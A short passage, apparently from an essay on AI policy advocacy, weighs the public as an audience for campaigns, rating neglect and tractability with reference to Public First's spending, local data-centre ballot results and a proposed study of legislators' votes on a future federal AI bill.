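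If public opinion proved to have a strong effect on policy, the public would probably be the best of the three audiences, because so few people have tried to reach it well. The neglect rating may already be a little out of date, because Public First's $63 million was mostly meant to influence voters, though an advertisement that never mentions AI does little to inform them about it.

Tractability depends on what campaigners ask the public to support. It should be rated high for a limit on a local building, given 40 wins out of 41. "Uncertain" is still a fair rating for a federal law on advanced AI, since Congress has not passed one. When such a bill reaches a vote, researchers could compare the votes of legislators whose districts held data-centre ballots with those of similar legislators whose districts did not. That would be a more direct test than any exit poll of whether local anger leads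 to support for rules on AI.
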